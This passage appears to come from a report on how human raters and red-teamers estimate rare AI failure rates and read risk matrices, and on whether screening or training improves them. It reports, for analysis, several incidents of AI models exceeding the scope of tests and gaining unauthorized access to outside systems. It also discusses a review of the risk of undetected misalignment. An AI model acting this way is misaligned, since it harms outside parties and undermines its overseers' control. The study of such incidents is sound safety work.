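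All the judges should use the same protocol. Comparing protocols would show whether debate makes numeracy matter less, as supporters of better procedures would predict, but it would require many more judges. Detecting a fall in the true correlation from 0.3 under consultancy to 0.1 under debate would take about 810 judges in each group, each answering 40 questions.

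## How red-teamers and risk assessors handle rare failures

A rater who compares answers all day sees many wrong ones and learns how common they are, but a red-teamer looking for a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses may never see it. Anyone deciding whether such a failure is rare enough must rely on calculation instead of experience, and can easily be wrong by a large factor. The evidence on rare failures comes mostly from AI testing, but the experiments that measured numeracy asked members of the public about floods.

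### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester runs a model on 300 typical requests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(no failures in n runs) = (1 − p)^n

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

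When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses on average, a test of 300 runs has about a 97% chance of missing it (0.9999^300 ≈ 0.97). In a million uses, the same failure will occur about 100 times.

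| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | almost 0% |

Seeing one failure doesn't make the estimated rate much more precise. The red-teamer with one success in 500 attempts would estimate 2,000 per million, but the 95% interval would run from about 50 to 11,000 even if the attempts were independent.

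The rule also assumes that runs are independent. If a tester tries 30 prompts ten times each, but the model nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the 300 runs give little more information than 30 would, and the upper bound is about 10% rather than 1%. The bound is based only on how unlikely a test with no failures would be at a given failure rate. The probability that the true rate is below 1% also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, for example from earlier versions of the model.

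### Forecasting failures that testing misses

Developers can't always run a test 300,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. The paper proposes getting more information from each query by measuring how likely it is to produce the failure, even if it usually doesn't. A tester can estimate this likelihood by running the query many times, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words.

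These small probabilities add up. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances of failure for n queries, then:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 10,000 queries that each have a 0.01% chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

Much of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries, and larger sets of queries tend to contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues found that when the highest failure probability in a set is written as a power of 10, such as 10⁻⁸, the exponent shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. In this invented example, the tester has measured the first two rows and forecast the others, with each exponent three-quarters of the one before.

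| Number of queries | Exponent | Failures per million tries of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | about 32 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | about 420 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but someone who reads "420 per million" still has to allow for anything from 42 to 4,200. The forecasts also depend heavily on which queries are in the test set, because the method uses only the ten riskiest. The method also assumes that real users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did.

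### When testers search for failures

Red-teamers deliberately break that assumption by choosing the attempts they think most likely to succeed and changing their approach as they learn. If a skilled red-teamer tries 300 times without producing a failure, that is better evidence that the failure is hard to produce than 300 typical requests without one. But the rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts are neither independent nor a sample of ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, that automated red-teaming can find where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is.

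The success rate among attempts is therefore only part of the risk. Suppose 20 of a red-teamer's 100 attempts succeed. If one in 100,000 real uses is an attempt of the same kind and quality, a million uses will include ten attempts and about two failures. If one in 1,000 is such an attempt, there will be about 200 failures. Attackers can also keep trying. Someone with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts, by the same calculation that underlies the rule of three. A rate that is acceptable for accidental failures may therefore be too high when the attacker is determined.

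The failure rate measured in a test can depend heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organizations. This is strong evidence that the model can behave this way. But the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

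When assessors count failures in existing records, the failure rate depends on what they divide by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one in 47,000. It found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Dividing the four cases by that larger total gives a rate of about one in 120 million.

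Neither rate measures the chance that a model with internet access will misuse it. All four incidents happened in one partner's evaluations, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet although the instructions said they had no access. The number of runs with that mistake would be a better denominator. In the larger search, only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, so most of the transcripts are irrelevant.

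Researchers have also tried to get a meaningful probability from targeted search. Eshra and colleagues specify a distribution of prompts, then estimate the probability of a failure in stages. If 10% of prompts produce an answer over some length, 10% of those produce a still longer one, and so on for four stages, the probability of the longest answers is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A tester needs far fewer runs to estimate each 10% than to observe the longest answers directly. The method worked with as few as 200 runs when tested on excessively long answers, a costly but not especially dangerous failure. However, the results varied substantially with the choice of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as failure rates in actual use.

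*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test closer to actual use. Researchers take past conversations, remove identifying details, have a new model write the next reply and check that reply for misbehaviour. A developer can then publish an expected failure rate before release and later compare it with the rate users encounter. But this is still direct sampling, so the rule of three limits what it can show about the rarest failures.

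### How people read risk matrices

Risk assessors often summarize their conclusions in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The UK's National Risk Register has used five likelihood categories, from below 0.2% to above 25%, with each covering probabilities about five times higher than the last. Labeling the categories 1 to 5 makes the steps look equal, but the higher steps are much larger changes in probability. Moving a risk from category 4 to 3 might cut its probability from 10% to 2%, or by 80 in 1,000, while moving one from category 2 to 1 might cut it from 0.4% to 0.08%, or by about 3 in 1,000.

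In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,426 people in the UK to see invented flood risks in a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short text. Participants answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and made 18 harder comparisons, such as which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more.

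People who saw the standard matrix got 85% of the basic questions right but only 42% of the comparisons. They could find a risk on the grid but often misjudged the distances between risks. Only the matrix with growing cells led to reliably better scores than text on the comparisons, and the gain was small (7.75 correct out of 18, against 7.21).

In a second experiment with 1,273 new participants, the researchers also varied the labels. Some people saw 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone learned that each step was a fivefold increase, so the larger numbers mainly served as a reminder. The larger numbers still raised the average comparison score from 7.61 to 10.39, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The benefit remained after the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the multiple off the axis.

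All participants took the Berlin and Schwartz numeracy tests plus one extra question. Numeracy significantly predicted comparison scores in both experiments. In the first, it did not predict whether people would rather reduce a risk's impact or its likelihood, a preference that depends partly on values. Sutherland and colleagues included numeracy mainly as a control, so the experiments provide much better evidence about layout than about numeracy. The results only partly support the presentation view, because people got just 61% of the comparisons right even with the best combination of labels and layout.

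Professional risk assessors may do better than the public, but participants who were used to risk matrices differed only slightly in numeracy from those who weren't. Sutherland and colleagues also cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes. A developer who grades AI risks from 1 to 5 should therefore label the axis with the multiple between grades, even if the readers are professionals.

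### Judging a risk without a count of failures

For the most serious risks, assessors have no failures to count, so they have to judge arguments about whether the risk is low. Suppose a company has operated AI models for 36 months without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 8% on the chance of a catastrophe each month. That is too high to be reassuring, and even the bound assumes next month's models will be like the earlier ones.

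Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, each of which on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely": experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment.

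Whether four weaker claims add up to a stronger one depends on how independent they are. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that a model is misaligned, and each claim rests on a check that a sound model is three times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. If the checks are independent, passing all four lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1%. But a model that hides its aims well might pass every check for the same reason. In the extreme case, the four checks count as one, and the probability falls only to 25%. The result also depends on how well each check detects problems. If a sound model is only 1.2 times as likely to pass each check, even four independent checks leave the probability at about 33%.

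These questions came up when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report came nowhere near ruling out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the reassuring results deserve much less weight than the number of supporting claims suggests.

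The reason for a low risk estimate matters as much as the estimate. If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, it will probably rise as they improve, whereas effective safeguards might keep it low for longer. Two assessors who both write "low" in a risk matrix could therefore expect very different levels of risk from the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, so readers might give a wholly favourable review less weight, but METR published its criticisms without redactions or changes to its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a correction that even a highly numerate reader of the public report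 could not have made.

### What testing teams could record

No published study appears to have measured red-teamers' numeracy, and very little is known about how accurately they estimate the rates of the failures they find. Evidence on whether they agree about severity is also scarce. Ghafouri and colleagues examined harmfulness scores from ordinary raters, some of whom gave near-identical requests very different scores, but red-teamers may be more consistent. Severity matters as much as probability because overstating either one tenfold overstates the expected harm tenfold.

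Testing teams could learn a good deal by recording who made each attempt, which model and safeguards it tested, whether it was randomly sampled from use or part of a search for failures, and whether it built on an earlier attempt. Without the names, they may mistake a change in staff for a change in the model. If a novice succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts on an old version and an expert succeeds in 20 of 100 on a new one, the new version could look twenty times worse even if it is no easier to break.

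The overlap between red-teamers' findings can help estimate how many failures nobody has found. Suppose one red-teamer finds 20 distinct failures, another working separately finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second found half of the failures the first one found, so their 15 may be about half of all the failures. That implies a total of 30, of which the pair have found 25. The true total is probably higher, because both people will tend to miss the failures that are harder to find.

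A team could measure its red-teamers' skill with probability more directly by having each one estimate, before release, how many times a failure will occur per million uses, and then comparing the estimates with later counts. People would need to check the monitor's flags for this comparison, because most flags may be false alarms when failures are rare. A second person should rate each failure's severity without seeing the first rating.

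The Brier score is a poor way to grade such estimates. If a failure's true rate is 0.01%, a forecast of 1% is a hundred times too high but worsens the expected score by only about 0.0001. Jones and colleagues therefore also measure how many powers of ten separate a forecast from the truth, which here is two. Ordinary averaging combines estimates of 0.01% and 1% into about 0.5%, which mostly reflects the higher estimate, while averaging their exponents as powers of ten gives 0.1%.

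If red-teamers also took a short numeracy test, researchers could check whether the more numerate ones made better estimates. One company's team would probably be too small, so several companies would have to pool their records. A study of 20 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was about 0.6 or higher, which is much stronger than most links between numeracy and judgment.

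## Whether screening and training produce better overseers

A developer who wants overseers with a better grasp of probability can select people who already have it or train its current overseers. Researchers have studied both approaches, but mostly with forecasters and members of the public. No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether screening raters for numeracy, or training them in it, improves their ratings. The evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, general psychology, and one experiment on how people learn to interpret an AI system's confidence.

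### Finding good forecasters

The surest way to find good forecasters is to see whose forecasts come true. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise a tournament organizer with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in the IARPA tournament that began in 2011, identified its "superforecasters" this way, but few AI developers could wait that long to hire a rater.

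Atanasov and Himmelstein also list quicker signs of skill. The rough order, from most to least predictive of accuracy, is past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as how often someone updates a forecast, psychological tests (including numeracy tests), and expertise such as degrees and publications.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared tests with track records as predictors of forecasting accuracy in IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In its first season, 326 volunteers took a 51-minute set of tests and then forecast world events for about eight months. The correlation with accuracy was about 0.21 for a combined score from four reasoning tests, including the Berlin test, and about 0.15 for the Berlin test alone. All the tests, combined with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variation in accuracy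 between forecasters.

Once 20 questions had resolved, forecasters' past performance, including how active they had been, predicted their later accuracy better than the tests did. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts someone had made, a sign of effort, predicted later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. After 80 questions, the best model explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters.

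Luck weakens all these correlations. Accuracy on one half of the season's questions correlated at only 0.36 to 0.40 with accuracy on the other half. Correcting for this would raise the correlation to just under 0.3 for the reasoning tests and about 0.2 for the Berlin test, both still modest.

### Faster and stronger tests

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger link. In the first study, 170 people recruited on Facebook took a wide range of cognitive tests, lasting about 103 minutes, and made 15 forecasts. Their average test scores correlated at 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. In a second study with 1,194 people and 36 forecasts, the correlation was about 0.67.

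A shorter set of six tests, including the Berlin test, did nearly as well. It took 17 minutes, and scores on it correlated at 0.61 with accuracy. One of the most useful tests measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger than 1. This test alone takes two or three minutes, and its scores correlated at more than 0.5 with accuracy.

Merkle and colleagues also worked out which test to give each person next. Their method extends one that examiners use for right-or-wrong questions, where a standard model is:

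P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + aθ))

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here θ is the person's ability, b is how easy the question is, and a is how well it separates more able people from less able ones. A question gives the most information when the person has a 50% chance of getting it right. At a 90% chance, it gives about a third as much. The computer estimates a person's ability after each test and picks the remaining test that should give the most information, or the most information per minute. When Merkle and colleagues simulated this with the data from their first study, nearly everyone got the tests in much the same order, so a developer could use one fixed list. The last half hour of testing added almost nothing.

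The forecasting task is probably part of the reason these tests predicted accuracy so much better than those in the tournament. Tournament forecasters chose which world events to forecast, and many answered only a few questions. Merkle and colleagues' participants all had to give a range of future values for quantities such as prices, and lost many points if the outcome fell far outside the range, so someone who misunderstands numbers can do very badly. The Facebook sample probably also varied more in ability than the tournament volunteers.

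The same research group developed a one-hour test that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasts. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, and that sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as known superforecasters.

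The 75% figure needs careful interpretation because such figures depend on whether researchers predict raw scores or estimates of skill with luck removed. If a set of forecasts has a reliability of 0.8, a test that explains 75% of the variance in skill explains only 60% of the variance in raw scores. According to the forecasting newsletter *Telling the Future*, an earlier version explained a little over 60%, and the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. The figures also depend on how similar the forecasts are, since success at a different kind of task is harder to predict. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes a design in which forecasts from three weeks of a seven-week study predicted the same people's forecasts from the first and last weeks.

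The table compares what each screen requires. The correlations come from different people and forecasts, so small gaps between them mean little. The 0.87 is based on treating the 75% as a squared correlation.

| Screen | What it takes | Correlation with forecasting accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin test | 4 questions | 0.15 | Himmelstein and colleagues |
| Four reasoning tests | Most of an hour | 0.21 | Himmelstein and colleagues |
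| Six quick tests | 17 minutes | 0.61 | Merkle and colleagues |
| Full set of tests | 103 minutes | 0.70 | Merkle and colleagues |
| Forecasting Proficiency Test | 1 hour, then a month or more until the forecasts resolve | 0.87 | *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* |
| One season's record | Several months | 0.70 | Karvetski and colleagues |

These tests are also better at finding poor forecasters than excellent ones. Most of the tests Merkle and colleagues used gave more information about people of low ability than high ability, and *Telling the Future* notes the same about the Forecasting Proficiency Test. A third of superforecasters scored below its 75th percentile, so a developer who hired only the top quarter would turn those superforecasters away. It would be safer to use the test to screen out the weakest applicants.

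### How much a screen improves a pool

Suppose a developer keeps only applicants who score above a cutoff. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, then:

average gain in performance = correlation × average test score of those kept

If test scores follow a bell curve, the top half of applicants score an average of 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. If those scores have a correlation of 0.25 with performance, keeping only the top half raises average performance by 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.20 standard deviations, above that of the average applicant. With a correlation of 0.7, the gain is 0.56 standard deviations.

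| Correlation of test with performance | Keep top half | Keep top fifth | Keep top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 1.23 |

A weak test also leads to many mistakes about individuals. At a correlation of 0.25, 42% of the rejected half would have performed better than the typical applicant, compared with 25% at a correlation of 0.7.

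In Recchia and colleagues' oversight experiment, the correlation between numeracy and accuracy was 0.25. If that correlation is real and holds for the judges' final answers, keeping only the more numerate half would raise average accuracy by about 5 percentage points, from 71% to 76%. The judges would also have scored about 76% by accepting every answer the model gave. If the true correlation is 0.11, the low end of the estimate, the gain would be only about 2 points.

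A developer could instead test applicants on the work itself. If judges' skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, a score on 20 questions with known answers would have a reliability of about 0.5, so it would correlate at about 0.7 with true skill. Keeping the top half of applicants would then raise accuracy by nearly 6 points, whether or not numeracy matters. At the pace in Recchia and colleagues' study, 20 questions would take each applicant over two hours, while a numeracy test takes a few minutes. Simple comparisons between two answers would be quicker, and a developer could hide the test questions among a new rater's paid work.

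Screening improves a group's combined forecast less than it improves the accuracy of the group's average member. When Himmelstein and colleagues gave more weight to forecasters with higher predicted skill, the combined forecast improved by only 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations in the first season. Almost any sensible way of identifying skilled forecasters produced most of that gain, so a developer who already averages many ratings has little reason to pay for the most precise test.

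### An hour of training in probability

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project as better at inductive reasoning and more open-minded than others. It adds that they had received training in probabilistic reasoning and thought forecasting required deliberate practice.

The project randomly assigned forecasters to receive the training or not. The training took less than an hour and taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to adjust as news came in. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's in each of four years. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.40, on the scale from 0 to 2, to between 0.36 and 0.38.

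In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) question whether the training improved foresight. They reanalysed data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the tournament. The usual Brier score averages a person's errors over all the days a question is open, weighting each day equally. Forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches, so they argue that late errors are more informative and should count for more. Under their preferred score, which gives steadily more weight to later days, training forecasters or putting them in teams may make no difference.

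The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two people forecast an event over four weeks, and the event happens. The weeks are weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Forecaster | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Equal weights | Rising weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A starts with a better forecast and never changes it, while B starts with a guess and updates it as news arrives. A scores better than B under equal weights, but worse under rising weights. Training that mostly teaches people to use base rates might likewise improve their early forecasts, when they have little other information. That would fit both findings, though it is only a guess.

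The usual score seems more relevant for most overseers, because a rater or judge typically sees a forecast only once, well before the outcome. The reanalysis gives a developer less reason to expect someone who monitors a risk over many months to benefit.

Training that reduces noise helps most when one person decides alone, because averaging several people's judgments also removes noise. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog post, summarizes a 2021 paper by Ville Satopää and colleagues that divided forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information. Training reduced noise slightly, and teamwork reduced it much more. In the earlier example, raters had a shared bias of 0.1 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. If training cuts the individual errors by a tenth, one rater's expected squared error falls by 17%, from 0.100 to 0.083. For the average of nine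 raters, it falls by only about 10%, from 0.020 to 0.018.

### Training in arithmetic

Correlations can't settle whether teaching people numeracy would improve their judgment, and very few experiments have tried to raise adults' numeracy and then tested the effect.

*The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments* (Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, 2021) reports an online training experiment. The arithmetic groups practised approximate addition or subtraction in six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, some with numerals and others with clouds of moving dots shown too briefly to count. A control group practised remembering sequences of squares. The analysis covered 321 people who finished, 259 of them in the arithmetic groups.

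Afterwards, the arithmetic groups averaged about 3.9 out of 7 on a test of probabilities and percentages, compared with 3.4 for the control group. They did no better than the control group at exact arithmetic, although that seems closer to what they had practised. Practising with dots worked about as well as practising with numerals.

The participants also estimated the chances of related events, such as a theft in the next year, a theft in the next five years, and a burglary in which something is stolen. Estimates are inconsistent if, for instance, they rate the burglary as more likely than theft in general, which is a conjunction error. On one measure, the arithmetic groups were inconsistent 33% of the time and the control group 42%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Another measure gave a significant result, but the averages printed for it point the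 opposite way from the paper's conclusion, apparently because of a misprint.

Chesney and colleagues conclude that numeracy improves the consistency of risk judgments, and their analysis suggests that higher numeracy scores account for the benefit. This is some of the only experimental support for the skill view's claim that numeracy is a cause, but it is limited. They planned to use two other judgment tasks but dropped them because numeracy did not have its usual effect on either. More than half of the people assigned to training did not finish or were excluded, which would be a problem for a company that wanted to train its whole workforce this way.

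Teaching a specific method can produce much larger gains on the problems it was designed for, as it did when gynaecologists learned to use natural frequencies. An overseer who reviews flagged outputs all day faces the same kind of problem and might gain more from an hour of training on base rates than from three hours of mental arithmetic.

### Learning from feedback

People can also learn how far to trust a particular model by seeing when it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people online. In each of 50 trials, participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI system's verdict on which colour had more dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the system was right and then found out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

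The system was right half the time. In the overconfident version, its confidence was typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best policy was to reject anything with confidence below about 75%. In the reversed version, its confidence was higher when it was wrong.

| Stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
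| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the overconfident version, people accepted 62% of the wrong verdicts at first but only 19% by the end. When confidence was reversed, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model close to the one Winman and colleagues proposed for less numerate people:

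perceived log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds

The number b is general trust in the system, and w is sensitivity to its stated confidence, which plays the same role as k in the earlier model. After each trial, people adjust both in proportion to their surprise. Suppose someone starts with b = 0 and w = 1, so they treat a stated 90% as a 90% chance that the system is right, and the system turns out to be wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, b falls to −0.09 and w to about 0.80. The next time the system states 90%, they treat it as 84%. The actual learning rates differed between people and between right and wrong answers.

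This is encouraging for oversight, because the experiment took about nine minutes and required no lessons in probability. It suggests that people who use the probability scale unevenly could learn to correct for it, at least with one system. But the task was unusually easy to learn, because the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that a perfect learner could have scored 97%. GPT-4.1's confidence in the puzzle game barely separated them. Participants also got an answer after every trial, which raters rarely do. They took no numeracy test, so it's unknown whether numerate people learn faster.

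A developer could give raters feedback by mixing questions with known answers into their work. This training would need regular updating as the model changes. If a new version is well calibrated, a rater who has learned to reject every answer stated with less than 75% confidence will reject answers stated at 70% that are usually right.

### How developers choose and train raters

The most detailed accounts AI developers have published of how they hire contractors are a few years old. In 2022, OpenAI described how it chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate requests. OpenAI looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers on the flagging and ranking, and scored the written answers for quality. The contractors received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared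 chat room.

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters did (73%). The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, but it gives no evidence that screening made raters more consistent.

Anthropic reported in 2022 that it had picked raters mainly by spot-checking their writing. It did not select them for agreement with its researchers, which it later measured at about 63%. In its 2023 account of Llama 2, Meta described testing applicants' grammar, reading and writing, then requiring them to match its team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. None of the three companies described a test of numeracy or calibration. Developers have since hired more specialists, such as doctors and programmers, but the German family doctors' results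 show that a professional qualification does not guarantee skill with probability.

Research on forecasting gives some support for choosing raters who agree with researchers. Agreement with the group is one of the better quick signs of forecasting skill, because a group's average is usually more accurate than most of its members. But when most of the group makes the same mistake, this method favors people who make it too. Screening doctors by their agreement with most of their colleagues on the mammogram question would reject the ones who got it right. Similarly, if a developer's researchers prefer unhedged answers to hedged ones, their screen will remove raters who reward appropriate hedging.

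### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use a high-risk AI system, for instance to sort job applications, to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The system's design must allow those people to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

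The law does not mention numeracy or set a test of competence. An overseer can hardly interpret a risk score correctly without understanding probability, so a regulator could interpret the law as requiring some numeracy. But an organization could also meet the requirement by giving overseers a short course on the software. These duties apply only to people who oversee a system in use, not to the raters whose choices shaped it during training.

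The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment moved that date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The delay gives organizations at least another year to decide what competence means, and gives regulators time to offer guidance.

### What screening could cost

Testing costs little. If a developer gives a 17-minute test to two applicants for each one it hires, and the new rater works for 40 hours, testing adds about 1.4% to the paid time. The larger drawback may be a narrower range of raters. Numeracy is correlated with education and differs greatly between countries, so a strict cutoff would exclude a much larger share of some groups than of others. That matters when raters judge what is offensive or helpful, since these judgments depend partly on experience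 and values.

A narrower pool of raters can also make the average rating worse, even if each rater is more accurate. Suppose screening cuts individual errors from 0.3 to 0.27, as in the training example, but the remaining raters think more alike, so the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.3. For a panel of nine, the part of the squared error that comes from individual mistakes then rises slightly, from 0.026 to 0.028. A developer can avoid much of this by using the test to assign work instead of to reject people. Raters who score well could handle forecasts, failure rates and stated confidence, while everyone continues to rate tone and usefulness.

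Tests also become less useful when people have taken them before or can get the answers elsewhere. Chesney and colleagues gave two of their number tests only after the training, because people do better the second time even if they have learned nothing. The Berlin questions and their answers are in published papers, and an applicant who takes the test at home can ask a chatbot. A developer would need new questions, supervision or a test hidden in the work. Machine-scored rationales could also be used to screen applicants, but a chatbot could write those too.

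### Whether forecasting skill carries over to rating

Some skills that predict good forecasting are relevant to oversight. Sensitivity to base rates helps overseers judge flagged outputs, and avoiding denominator neglect helps them compare failure rates. But a rater who compares two pieces of prose may have no numbers to work with. The tournament raters were active forecasters, yet their ratings barely predicted which forecasts would be accurate. In Chesney and colleagues' experiment, training did not even carry over from rough arithmetic to exact arithmetic.

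A developer could test the transfer directly by randomly assigning raters to an hour of training on base rates, practice with feedback, or unrelated training. Each rater would then judge 40 new pairs of answers with a known better choice. If raters average 70% and their skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer would need about 95 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, and about 590 to detect a 2-point improvement. Large companies employ enough raters for either. Half of the pairs should involve stated probabilities and half should not, to show whether any benefit extends beyond problems that state them. Raters should also judge another set some weeks later, because Chesney and colleagues tested people immediately after their last session, so they could not tell how long the improvement lasted.
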